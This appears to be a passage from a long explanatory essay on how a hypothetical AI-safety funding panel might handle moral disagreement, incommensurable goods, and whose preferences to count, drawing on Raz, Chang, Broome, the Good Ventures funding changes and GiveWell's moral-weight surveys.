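Even if there is no objective moral truth, people can use argument to find mistakes in their values by their own standards. Suppose a donor prefers alignment research to safety standards, safety standards to audits, and audits to alignment research. If she is funding audits, she might pay $10,000 to switch to standards, then $10,000 to switch to alignment research, then $10,000 to switch back to audits. She would be $30,000 poorer and funding the same project as before.

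But the argument does not determine which preference she should give up. Carlsmith also asks why consistency should override her other values rather than be one among many, though he thinks there are reasons to give it a special place.

Correcting factual errors can change a ranking too. If Daniel gives preventing extinction a low priority because he thinks only future people would benefit, Jones's model should make him reconsider, because it supported large spending for the sake of people alive now.

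Reflection can also make a view more precise. Suppose Ruth asks Daniel whether it would be wrong to bury toxic waste that will poison people in 200 years, and he says yes. She then asks why people that far in the future count for nothing when he chooses grants. He might reply that poisoning people who will exist is different from failing to bring people into existence. That is a reasonable answer, but it commits him to caring about preventing an AI-backed dictatorship that would leave later generations alive and oppressed. He may have to change some of his grants, even though he has not accepted Ruth's view of extinction.

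Argument may not settle a disagreement between people who are consistent and well informed. If Street is right, nobody could talk her Caligula out of cruelty by pointing to a fact he had missed. The panel could face a milder version of this, with three consistent value systems and no argument to decide between them. Realism would not necessarily help, because if moral facts do not depend on what people think, everyone could be mistaken about them, and realism alone does not provide a way to find out whether they are.

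### Do all preferences count equally?

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports Street's argument that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better. If she is right, no such standard makes these senses equally good either. Concluding that all preferences count equally therefore requires a moral premise, such as that people deserve an equal say when nobody can prove that their own values are better. Many people would accept that premise, but it needs its own defence.

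Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, makes a similar distinction. Metaethical relativism is the view that there is no single true or most justified morality. Normative relativism is the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. Someone can believe that there is no single true morality and still interfere to stop cruelty, simply because she opposes it.

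It also matters whether the equality is between people or between preferences. Ruth and Daniel are treated as equals if each gets one vote, but giving equal weight to every preference would count a passing whim as much as a lifelong conviction, and a preference based on a factual error as much as an informed one.

Enoch argues against subjectivism from the idea that conflicting preferences should be treated equally. If two friends want to spend an afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other a film, they should compromise or toss a coin. But if they find a stray dog, and one wants to look after it while the other wants to torture it, the first friend should not agree to toss a coin. According to the review of Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reasons that if moral conflicts were only conflicts of preference, an impartial solution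 would be appropriate in the dog case too. Since it is not, he concludes that views such as subjectivism are false.

A subjectivist can reply that the rule about compromise is itself a moral rule. She can apply it to tennis and films and refuse to apply it to torture, because she cares about the dog. Ruth and Daniel's dispute is more serious than choosing a film, but neither wants to hurt anyone, so they may decide to compromise whichever account of morality is true.

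### May the owner of the money decide?

The third conclusion needs a premise about property. Suppose Ruth is rich and says that, since no ranking is objectively right, hers should decide how her money is spent. Daniel could start from the same claim and argue that the people exposed to the risks should decide, and someone else could argue for a majority vote. Each adds a different moral premise, and Ruth's is about the rights of owners. If no moral claim is objectively true, none of these premises is, so the claim that values are not objective does not help to choose between them.

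"May" is also ambiguous. Even if the law lets Ruth fund whatever she likes, others can still criticise her choice, and it could be a mistake by the standards she would hold after reflection. Whether donors have a moral right to the final say depends on who has standing, that is, a claim to have their preferences or interests counted.

The conclusions about equality and ownership also conflict with each other. If everyone's preferences count equally, the owner's preferences alone cannot settle the matter, so no consistent claim about the nature of values can entail both conclusions.

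### What changes in practice

Realists have reason to treat disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong. If there is an objective answer, and Daniel is as careful and well informed as Ruth, she cannot simply assume that he is the one who is wrong. She might become less confident in her own ranking and hedge by giving some money to projects that would be best if he were right. How much she should give depends on how to act under moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which value system is right.

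An anti-realist may see a disagreement about values as only two people wanting different things. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith compares such a conflict, seen from outside, to one between an AI system that maximises paperclips and another that maximises staples. On this view, neither goal is objectively right, so the two systems can fight or make a deal.

The difference is often smaller than this. A subjectivist who believes in idealised preferences can also treat disagreement as a warning. If Daniel is much like her and has reached a different view after reflection, she may have overlooked something that would change her mind. A realist who is sure that Daniel is wrong may still have to negotiate with him if the panel needs his agreement. Rawls thought that political debates reach a stalemate when each side claims to defend the only true view and accuses the other of failing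 to see it. He therefore treated objectivity as the practical problem of how people who disagree can agree on what to do.

Realists and anti-realists both have reason to begin by checking the facts, stating the values openly, looking for inconsistencies, and then searching for options that do better under every value system in dispute. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have $1 million each. If she funds alignment research and he funds audits, their grants together score 11 for long-run survival and 14 for people alive now. If they instead put $1.8 million into safety standards and $200,000 into audits, the scores rise to 12.8 and 14.6. Two anti-realists could agree to this as a bargain, because each gets more of what they want. A realist who was unsure which value system was correct could choose it as a hedge, because it does better under both.

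Hedging and bargaining can differ more sharply when some of those affected have no bargaining power. A realist who hedges can give weight to a value system because it might be true, even if nobody on the panel holds it. In a negotiation, influence goes to people who have something to offer or withhold. Forethought points out that chickens cannot organise, strike or speak up for themselves, and people who do not yet exist cannot complain. An anti-realist may care about them as much as a realist does, but a bargain protects them only if a participant insists on it or the rules require it.

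## Can goods without a common measure be ranked?

Ruth and Daniel each know which good they put first. Miriam, a third member of the panel, cares about both human survival and the people AI systems harm now, but has no rate for trading one against the other. She must choose between two grants of $1 million. One would pay for alignment research, which scores 10 points for long-run survival and 4 for people alive now. The other would pay for audits, which score 1 and 10. She accepts all four numbers, but neither grant seems to her to do more good overall, and it would be odd to call them equally good.

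### Five kinds of hard comparison

Miriam's difficulty could have several causes, which are easy to confuse.

| Description | What it would mean for the two grants |
|---|---|
| Incommensurable | No single unit measures both benefits, though one grant may still be better |
| Incomparable | Neither grant is better, and they are not equally good |
| Roughly equal | The grants can be compared, but only imprecisely, so a small improvement to one need not make it better |
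| Vaguely ranked | It is neither true nor false that the alignment grant is better |
| Unknown | One grant is better, or they tie, but Miriam cannot tell which |

Incommensurable goods can be easy to rank. The idea of incommensurability goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, adds that both lengths can be measured with real numbers, so even this pair has a common measure. Miriam can likewise be sure that preventing extinction matters more than sparing one job applicant an unfair rejection, without being able to say how many times more.

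The idea of rough equality comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. Neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but may still not be better than the novelist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that "roughly equal" here does not mean that the difference is small or the choice unimportant. Parfit thought the comparison would remain imprecise even for someone who knew all the facts.

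Ordinary words can be vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. "Does more good" may have borderline cases too. If Miriam's problem is instead ignorance, the grants have a definite ranking and more study might reveal it.

Her difficulty also depends on the standard she uses to compare the grants. Alignment research is clearly better for survival, and audits are clearly better for fairness in hiring. She gets stuck only when she asks which is better overall.

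Some people call two goods incommensurable when they mean that one always takes priority over the other. A donor might believe that any reduction in extinction risk, however small, outweighs any reduction in present harm, however large. That donor can easily rank a grant that reduces extinction risk against one that reduces present harm, but would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk to ending all the harm AI does today. A milder version gives survival this priority only when the cut in risk is large enough.

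Chang doubts that goods have the same order of importance in every choice. She describes an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day, but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Chang does not think the doctor has misjudged the value of life, because living well involves balancing several goods.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability tries to rule out a tie. Joseph Raz gave a version in 1986 about someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Applied to Miriam's grants, it has four steps:

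1. Neither the alignment grant nor the audits grant is better.
2. Adding $10,000 to the audits grant makes it better than it was.
3. The larger audits grant is still not better than the alignment grant.
4. So the two original grants were not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If two bags of rice weigh exactly the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier than the other. The extra $10,000 would raise the audits' scores from 1 to 1.01 for survival and from 10 to 10.1 for people alive now. It would be surprising if such a small gain settled Miriam's choice, or if adding the money to alignment research instead settled it the other way.

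Critics can question steps 1 and 3, because Miriam may only be reporting her own uncertainty. Someone lifting two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a letter is added to one of them, but either one is heavier or they weigh the same.

Defenders can reply that Miriam already has all the scores, so she could only be ignorant of how much each score matters. A moral realist can believe there is a fact about this even if nobody can discover it. This is harder for a subjectivist to believe, because Miriam's attitudes may not favour either grant, even after reflection.

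Another objection comes from the logic of words such as "better". Some philosophers argue that, for any two things, one is at least as good as the other. If they are right, one of the argument's premises must be false, however convincing it looks.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness?

Raz concluded that options like Miriam's are incomparable. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, calls this the standard account. On this account, it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good. The main objection is that the options might still be related in some other way.

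In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She therefore uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options that stand in none of the four relations. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but her reasoning can also apply to the grants.

An alignment grant of $100, which might buy an hour or two of a researcher's time, is clearly worse than $1 million of audits, so the two are comparable. If the grant grows by $100 at a time, it reaches $1 million after 9,999 steps. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable, so the $1 million grant should still be comparable with the audits. If the small-improvement argument has shown that neither is better and that they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

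Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. If "comparable" is vague, a step that looks safe once may not be safe 9,999 times. If it is precise, Elson argues, Chang's reasoning either assumes its conclusion or gives her opponents no reason to accept it. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also criticises the claim about small changes.

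John Broome thinks that when two goods are hard to compare, it is vague which is better. Suppose audits and alignment research were incomparable over a range of audit budgets, and audits were better above that range. The range would surely have no exact upper limit. At $3 million, for example, it might be clearly false that alignment research was better, but unclear whether audits were better.

Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that option B is better than option A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. By that principle, the $3 million of audits would be better, so this would not be a borderline case. The same reasoning would rule out every other borderline case at the edge of the range. Broome thinks vagueness is undeniable, so he rejects incomparability instead. On his view, it is indeterminate throughout the range which grant is better.

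The main objection is to the principle itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to it. In the $3 million case, there may be a stronger case for calling audits better than for calling them worse. That could be a reason to fund them, but it does not obviously follow that they are better. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on the principle.

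Chang replies that hard comparisons differ from borderline uses of a word. People can settle whether to call someone bald by choosing a cut-off, but if Miriam stipulated that "more good" favours audits, she would still wonder how the grants really compared.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but it may make little difference to what Miriam should do next. On all three views, she could know everything about the two projects and still be unable to say which is better. If she is only missing facts, more research could help, so she has reason to look for them before calling the projects incomparable.

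### Choosing without a complete ranking

A strict rule would let Miriam choose a grant only if it was at least as good as every other option. Neither grant passes that test, so she could not justify choosing either. But funding nothing would be worse than both, because it would score zero on both of her scales.

The economist Amartya Sen defended a weaker rule, under which an option is permissible if nothing available is better. Under it, Miriam may choose either grant. Chang rejects this rule for options that are truly incomparable, because she thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between them. But she allows a choice between options on a par, so if she is right about parity, Miriam may still choose either.

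Sen's rule can also apply to the whole panel, if one project counts as better than another only when it does better under all three value systems. None of the panel's four projects is worse than another on all three scales, so all four remain permissible. Three of them each come first on one scale, and the fourth, safety standards, loses to a different project on each scale. The hypothetical fifth project, which scored 5 on every scale, would not be permissible.

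This is a weak test, because a project can pass by doing well on a single scale. AI-welfare research passes even though it scores zero on benefits to people alive now. The panel needs another way to choose among the projects that pass.

### Can permissible choices leave a funder worse off?

If Miriam may choose either of two incomparable options, a series of permissible choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she has given the $1 million to alignment research, and an administrator offers to move it to audits for a fee of $10,000. The remaining $990,000 of audits is neither better nor worse than the original grant, so she may accept. Later, the administrator offers to move the money back for another $10,000. She may accept again, because $980,000 of alignment research is neither better nor worse than $990,000 of audits.

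Miriam now has the project she started with but $20,000 less to spend on it, so its scores have fallen from 10 and 4 to 9.8 and 3.92. Philosophers call this a money pump. The donor with circular preferences lost money because she wanted to make each swap, whereas Miriam lost it because her rule permits both swaps even though she has no preference for either.

One reply is that repeated switching can destroy a project's value. A research team that loses its grant every few months will achieve little, so Miriam has a reason to stay with her first choice. But this reason would not apply if the administrator offered both swaps before either team had hired anyone, because switching would then cost only the fees.

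Broome replies that earlier choices limit later ones. When Miriam gave up $1 million of alignment research for $990,000 of audits, she also decided against any smaller alignment grant, so she should refuse the second swap. She may still accept it if she disowns her first choice, and Broome does not think it irrational to end up worse off in that way. He finds her position puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once.

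Chang has a similar reply for options on a par. She thinks that when a person's other reasons do not decide between two options, committing to one can create a new reason to stick with it.

If these replies are right, what a funder may do depends partly on what she has already turned down, so two funders with the same values and the same offer could have different permissible choices. This is easier to accept for one person than for a panel, because a panel's new members did not make the earlier decisions. A panel could protect itself by recording the options it has rejected and refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than one of them.

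### When the outcomes are uncertain

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raises another problem, which concerns options that Miriam cannot rank and whose outcomes she does not know. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* explains it with two holidays hidden in boxes, one of which also contains $20. The same problem can arise with grants.

Suppose two funds, North and South, would each pass Miriam's $1 million on to one project. A fair coin flip has already determined which fund supports alignment research and which supports audits, but Miriam does not know the result. A matching donor will add $10,000 to whichever project North supports.

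| Fund | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| North | Alignment research + $10,000 | Audits + $10,000 |
| South | Audits | Alignment research |

The obvious case for North is that both funds offer an even chance of each project, and North adds $10,000. But Miriam also knows that North's result is not better than South's, however the coin landed. If it landed heads, she has no preference between the larger alignment grant and the audits, and if it landed tails, she has none between the larger audits grant and the alignment research.

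Doody shows that the principles behind these two arguments conflict. Without a matching donor, North would offer the same chances as South, so Miriam should be indifferent between them. North with the donor is better than North without, however the coin lands, so she should prefer North with the donor to South. But if she need not prefer an option that can never turn out better than the alternative, she is free to choose South. Anyone who allows incomplete rankings has to give up at least one of these principles.

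Philosophers still disagree about whether people should take the bonus. Hare thinks they should, because Miriam can say anything in favour of North that she can say in favour of South, and North also comes with $10,000. His critics reply that she cares about what her money actually achieves, and she already knows that North will not achieve anything she prefers.

The panel's scores give some support to Hare's answer. Averaged over the coin toss, South scores 5.5 for long-run survival and 7 for people alive now, while North scores about 5.56 and 7.07. Ruth and Daniel rank the projects differently, but both expect more from North and would advise Miriam to choose it. Daniel would wish she had chosen South if the coin turned out to have landed heads, but a panel has to decide before it knows the outcome.

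### What incommensurability means for a budget

Incommensurability alone does not require anyone to split a budget, though funders including Coefficient Giving have cited it when explaining why they spread their money across causes. If the panel spent all $6 million on alignment research, every other plan would score lower for long-run survival, so none would be better on all three scales. Spending everything on alignment research is therefore permissible. Someone arguing that the panel should split the money would need another reason, such as diminishing returns or fairness between its members.

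Some ways of splitting the money are clearly bad. Suppose the panel gives $2 million each to alignment research, audits and AI-welfare research, in order to fund the top-ranked project under each value system. The table compares the total scores for this split with those from spending all the money on safety standards.

| Plan | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being |
|---|---|---|---|
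| $2 million to each favourite | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| $6 million to safety standards | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The even split is worse on every scale, so the panel can reject it without deciding how the three scales compare. Other plans that fund two or more of these favourites can also be rejected, because moving a dollar from each of two favourites to safety standards raises at least two of the scores and lowers none. This result depends on the invented scores and on constant returns, but the panel could make the same check with real estimates.

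Large differences can also settle comparisons between unlike goods. Miriam cannot rank $1 million of audits against $1 million of alignment research, but she may be sure that $20 million of audits would do more good than the research. A funder who calls two causes incomparable should therefore say whether they would still be incomparable if one were ten times as effective.

The panel could also agree on an exchange rate between its scales. Aristotle denied that money could truly measure every good but, as Chang notes, suggested that it might measure them well enough for practical purposes. A government does something similar when it compares the cost of safety equipment with a monetary value for the lives the equipment would save. If the goods have no common unit, setting the rate means deciding how to trade them off, and the people who set it should be ready to defend it.

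What the panel may fund also depends on which value systems it counts. If it ignored the suffering column, AI-welfare research would be left with scores of 2 for long-run survival and 0 for people alive now. Alignment research scores higher on both, so funding AI-welfare research would no longer be permissible.

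## Whose preferences should count?

The panel gives its three value systems weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and those weights depend on whose preferences are counted. They could reflect the wishes of the donor who supplied the $6 million, the views of the staff who advise on grants, or the fears of people whom AI systems might harm. Each of these groups has a claim to be counted, as do some groups that cannot speak for themselves.

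Counting someone's interests is different from giving them a vote. Doctors consider a baby's interests when they choose a treatment, though the baby has no say. Likewise, a funder can accept that hens matter without trying to work out how they would vote. Conversely, a scientist on a grants committee votes on projects that may never affect her.

| Group | Basis of its claim | Can it take part in the decision? |
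|---|---|---|
| Donors | They supply the money | Yes, and they usually have the last word |
| Grantmaking staff | They know the projects | Yes |
| Technical experts | They know what is likely to work | Yes |
| People exposed to the risk | Their lives, jobs and freedoms are at stake | Yes, though usually only a sample of them |
| Future people | Their lives and freedoms are at stake | No, someone else must speak for them |
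| Animals and AI systems | They may be able to suffer | Animals cannot; AI systems can answer questions, but the answers may not express preferences |

### Donors and the Good Ventures case

Donors can say that the money is theirs and that they could have spent it on themselves. They might also give less if other people directed their gifts. A donor's wishes can greatly affect which work gets funded. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was the main source of the money that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed to grantees. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to withdraw from several areas that Open Philanthropy had been funding or hoped to fund.

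Good Ventures said publicly that the cuts amounted to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It explained that working in so many areas had overextended it and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in more strongly. It took sole responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

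The statement did not list the areas, but a commenter on Berger's forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences). Berger had given digital minds as an example of a new area that his staff wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. A reply in another forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, said that Good Ventures' decision left Rethink Priorities without secure funding for its projects on invertebrates and wild animals, except for its insect work, which another funder had agreed to support through 2026.

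Moskovitz defended the decision below Berger's post. He said it was too narrow to see it only as worry about bad publicity, as many readers did. Controversial areas also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had thought for a long time about funding work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and was still not convinced. He thought digital minds deserved moral concern, but he feared that funding research on them would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity. He hoped another donor would fund that research.

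Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money supported, even indirectly. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later backed a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for the district attorney, but he said people in the city still blamed him. He once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but staff convinced him that critics would hold him responsible for those too. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for one community he had helped to fund, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

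That is a different kind of preference from Ruth's or Daniel's. They disagree about which outcomes matter most, whereas Moskovitz was willing to accept a worse expected outcome to avoid funding certain things himself. The three-factor formula doesn't account for such a preference, but any adviser to a living donor has to.

His main critic was Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and could no longer get Open Philanthropy grants. Habryka argued that people who aim to control AI minds should ask whether those minds have moral value. He thought the new policy amounted to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, which would discourage researchers from following arguments to their conclusions. He also believed that unusual research had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn, so dropping it would reduce the field's total support. Moskovitz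 believed that the movement had instead become less attractive to other funders as it expanded into more areas, but neither man offered evidence that could settle the disagreement.

Habryka added that staff could no longer recommend some of the grants they thought most cost-effective. Berger agreed that this applied to a "non-trivial" share, but said that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement. Other commenters were more sympathetic, and one thought it healthy for projects to be funded by people who wholeheartedly believed in them.

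In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Open Philanthropy had already reported surprising early success in working with other funders in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. More donors would make each one's preferences less decisive. Until there are more, an area can lose its main source of money because two people no longer have time or patience for it, even if nobody has changed their mind about its importance.

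### The democratic objection

A donor's freedom to buy a yacht is easier to defend than her freedom to shape public policy, because the yacht affects few other people. Reich's *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* describes foundations as a way of giving the rich an institutional voice in a democracy. Foundations answer to almost nobody, follow their donors' wishes indefinitely and receive generous tax subsidies. If a donor's tax bill falls by 35 cents for every dollar she gives, a gift of $6 million costs the treasury $2.1 million, so other taxpayers help pay for priorities they did not choose.

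The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can be objectionable even when it does good. It may give donors power over matters that citizens should decide together, or donors may treat the people they help as unable to judge what is good for them. On this view, a foundation that chose excellent AI safety policies for a country would still have made a decision that belonged to others.

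In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar criticism of the study of existential risk. They argue that the field has long been dominated by an approach they call techno-utopian, which defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value and relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Forethought's threshold for survival, which even a pleasant world might fail to meet, is an example of what worries them. They consider it undemocratic for a field concerned with humanity as a whole to rely on such values, especially when those values suit elites who are helping to create the risks.

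Reich still sees what he calls a discovery role for foundations. Because they don't need to win elections or make a profit, they can pay for experiments that take decades, and governments can later adopt whatever works. According to Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, he also sees a case for foundations as a counterweight to government orthodoxy, since they can fund public goods that officials overlook. Animals and foreigners can't vote, so a private funder may be the only one willing to pay for work on their behalf.

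These defences support some grants better than others. A foundation that pays for trials of a new safety test leaves a government free to adopt or ignore the test, but if it pays for a campaign to pass a law, it is trying to influence the decision itself. Pluralism also requires enough independent donors, but AI safety still depends heavily on one couple's money.

Someone can accept much of Cremer and Kemp's criticism and still want to spend heavily on preventing extinction. An unpopular moral view may be correct, and Jones's case for large spending did not depend on such a view. But Cremer and Kemp's criticism is a reason not to treat one group's definition of a good future as if everyone had agreed to it.

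### Grantmaking staff and technical experts

Staff read the applications, talk to the researchers and see which earlier grants failed. They also know how changing one weight would affect the whole list of grants, which a donor or a member of the public may not know. For several years GiveWell relied on its staff for moral weights partly because they understood the question and how GiveWell would use the answers.

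GiveWell (2020) later explained why it had stopped relying on its staff's moral weights alone. The staff were few, had no special ability to make moral judgements, and had limited knowledge of what life was like for the people its grants helped. The weights could also change sharply when people joined or left, which made it hard for charities to know what GiveWell would value the next year.

An organisation can reduce these problems by publishing its staff's weights and combining them with other people's. It still cannot avoid staff judgement, because somebody has to write the survey questions and decide what to do with strange answers. Staff who advise a donor may also have to recommend what she values instead of what they value. Moskovitz said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff, and Berger noted that his organisation only recommends grants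 and does not control the couple's money.

Technical experts have a strong claim to be heard on facts. A specialist in detecting deception can judge far better than Daniel whether a detector will work, but her expertise helps her much less in judging whether detecting deception matters more than fairness in hiring. Likewise, the researchers who answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey had no special authority to decide which harms were worth counting.

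Experts also choose their fields, and people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become alignment researchers. A poll of alignment researchers will therefore probably overstate how worried other informed people would be. Excluding these researchers would still be a mistake, because people who know less may rank outcomes based on false beliefs about which ones are possible. A panel can instead ask experts conditional questions, such as which project would do most to protect people alive now. An expert can answer that without deciding how much those people should count.

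### People exposed to the risk

People who might lose their lives, jobs or freedom have an obvious claim to be counted, and they often know things that donors do not. Someone who has lived on very little can judge better than a foundation's staff what an extra month's income would change. That is why GiveWell paid for a survey of people living in poverty, and it is also a reason to ask job applicants about automated hiring.

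The number of people affected depends on the risk. A biased hiring system affects the people who apply through it, while human extinction would affect everyone alive. Giving everyone at risk a vote would require a world election for alignment research and a much smaller one for audits. In practice, decision-makers would have to consult a sample, through a survey or a citizens' panel, for example. Some people go further and claim a right to refuse risks that others impose on them, which would require a rule based on consent.

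People can also be asked about a harm before or after they experience it, and health economists have long disagreed about which answers to use. These economists rate conditions on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. One method is to ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Someone who answers six gives the condition a rating of 0.6.

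Members of the public who imagine an illness often rate it as worse than patients who have it do. Suppose the public's average rating is 0.6 and the patients' is 0.8, where 1 is full health. A cure then adds 0.4 for each year of life by the public's rating but only 0.2 by the patients', so using the patients' rating would halve the estimated benefit of a cure. It would also make treatments that extend patients' lives without curing them look a third more valuable, because each extra year would count as 0.8 instead of 0.6.

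Those who prefer patients' ratings say that patients know what the illness is like, while healthy people tend to focus on the initial shock and forget that people adapt. Others reply that patients may have adapted by lowering their hopes, and that this should not reduce their claim to a cure. They add that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might need it one day. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, uses the public's ratings.

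Both arguments apply to some of the harms that AI causes. A worker whose employer monitors her with software knows how that feels, but she may have stopped expecting privacy. Nobody has experienced extinction the way a patient has experienced an illness, so everyone has to imagine it, and the people who have thought about it longest are mostly those who chose to study it.

### GiveWell's mixture

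GiveWell's moral weights are one funder's attempt to combine several groups' preferences. In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports 1,820 respondents. In some questions, IDinsight asked how much people valued a lower risk of death. In others, respondents chose between two programmes for their community, one that would save lives and one that would give out cash.

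Survey respondents valued saving lives more than GiveWell's staff had, and valued saving children under five more than saving older people. The median staff member had valued saving a young child as much as doubling one person's consumption for 50 years. After the survey, GiveWell raised this to 100 years, though it also drew on other work.

The survey had a serious problem because about 38 percent of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even when the cash on offer reached $10 million. They may have held a firm moral conviction, wanted to appear virtuous or found the questions confusing. If GiveWell had taken their answers literally, hardly any programme that raised incomes could have competed with one that saved lives.

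In 2020 GiveWell revised how it valued deaths at different ages, using three sources.

| Source | Share | GiveWell's reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 of its largest donors | 60% | Their answers seemed the most plausible and distinguished newborns from one-year-olds |
| Years of life lost | 30% | A common measure that broadly resembled the IDinsight results |
| One staff member's weights from 2018 | 10% | They were close to the staff median and covered every age group |

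GiveWell based its new age weights on years of life lost, which measures how much longer each person could have expected to live. The preferences of the people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya did not directly affect the weights, because the survey answers were too uneven. For example, the answers gave seven- and eight-year-olds a much higher value than children of six or nine, probably because few people had answered about each age.

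The mixture raised the value of preventing a young child's death from malaria from 100 to 116.9 and lowered the value for people aged five or over from 100 to 83.1. A value of 1 represents doubling one person's consumption for a year. With these changes, the cost-effectiveness of three of GiveWell's recommended charities, which worked on malaria and vitamin A, rose by 4 to 13 percent relative to GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

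Some critics complained that GiveWell was imposing the values of rich countries on poor ones, because donors and staff together held 70 percent of the weight. That is a fair criticism of the age weights. But the ratio between saving a life and raising income is more important, and it had already moved towards the survey's results in 2019 and stayed roughly the same in 2020. Still, GiveWell gave donors the largest share mainly because it found their answers the most plausible. A funder that chooses its sources this way is using its own values to decide whose values to use.

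The ratio matters less for some decisions than for others. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) gives a very rough estimate that $10,000 could either double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. If preventing a death is worth 100 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, the malaria programme produces 200 units of value and the cash produces 15. At the old staff ratio of 50, the malaria programme still leads by 100 to 15, and cash comes out ahead only at a ratio below 7.5. These figures leave out the wider benefits of cash. When two programmes are closer in value, the ratio can determine which one is funded, and GiveWell says its weights have made it harder for programmes that raise incomes to qualify.

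GiveWell remains dissatisfied with its weights. In January 2025 it recommended a $299,083 grant to IDinsight to review newer research and test better questions (GiveWell, *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, 2025). It estimated only a 15 percent chance that a full follow-up survey, if funded, would change its ratio for young children by more than half.

In tests in Kenya and India, researchers gave people more time to think, asked them to explain the questions back and tried ways of rewarding honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said no number of cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a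 young woman, nearly everyone refused to choose the cash.

IDinsight concluded that its 2019 method was still the best available for comparing lives with income, and suggested that future studies let people reflect together before they answer. Similar results six years apart make it less likely that respondents were simply confused, but don't rule this out. IDinsight also suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. That praise calls for some caution, because GiveWell paid for the work and gave donors the largest share in its 2020 mixture. But few other funders have asked the people they aim to help for their moral weights.

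### What citizens would pay

A government has less freedom than a donor to act on an unusual moral view, because it spends other people's money and can force them to pay. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments should therefore base their catastrophe policy on what their own citizens are willing to pay for.

Shulman and Thornley reject one common longtermist argument as a guide for governments. It starts from the claim that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which many people do not believe. Governments that acted on it might also have to impose extreme sacrifices on everyone alive for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction. Citizens would not accept such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley base their own case only on the interests of people alive now.

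They start with published estimates, mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, of the risks over the next century. These are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

That is about 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley consider only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An average American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is therefore 5/9 × 1.85, or about 1 percent, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They admit that the estimate for AI is the most speculative of the three.

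Cost-benefit analysis can put a dollar value on a change in this risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure American agencies use. A programme that lowered everyone's risk by one in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole United States. On this argument, the government should fund the programme if it costs less than that, even if future generations are given no weight.

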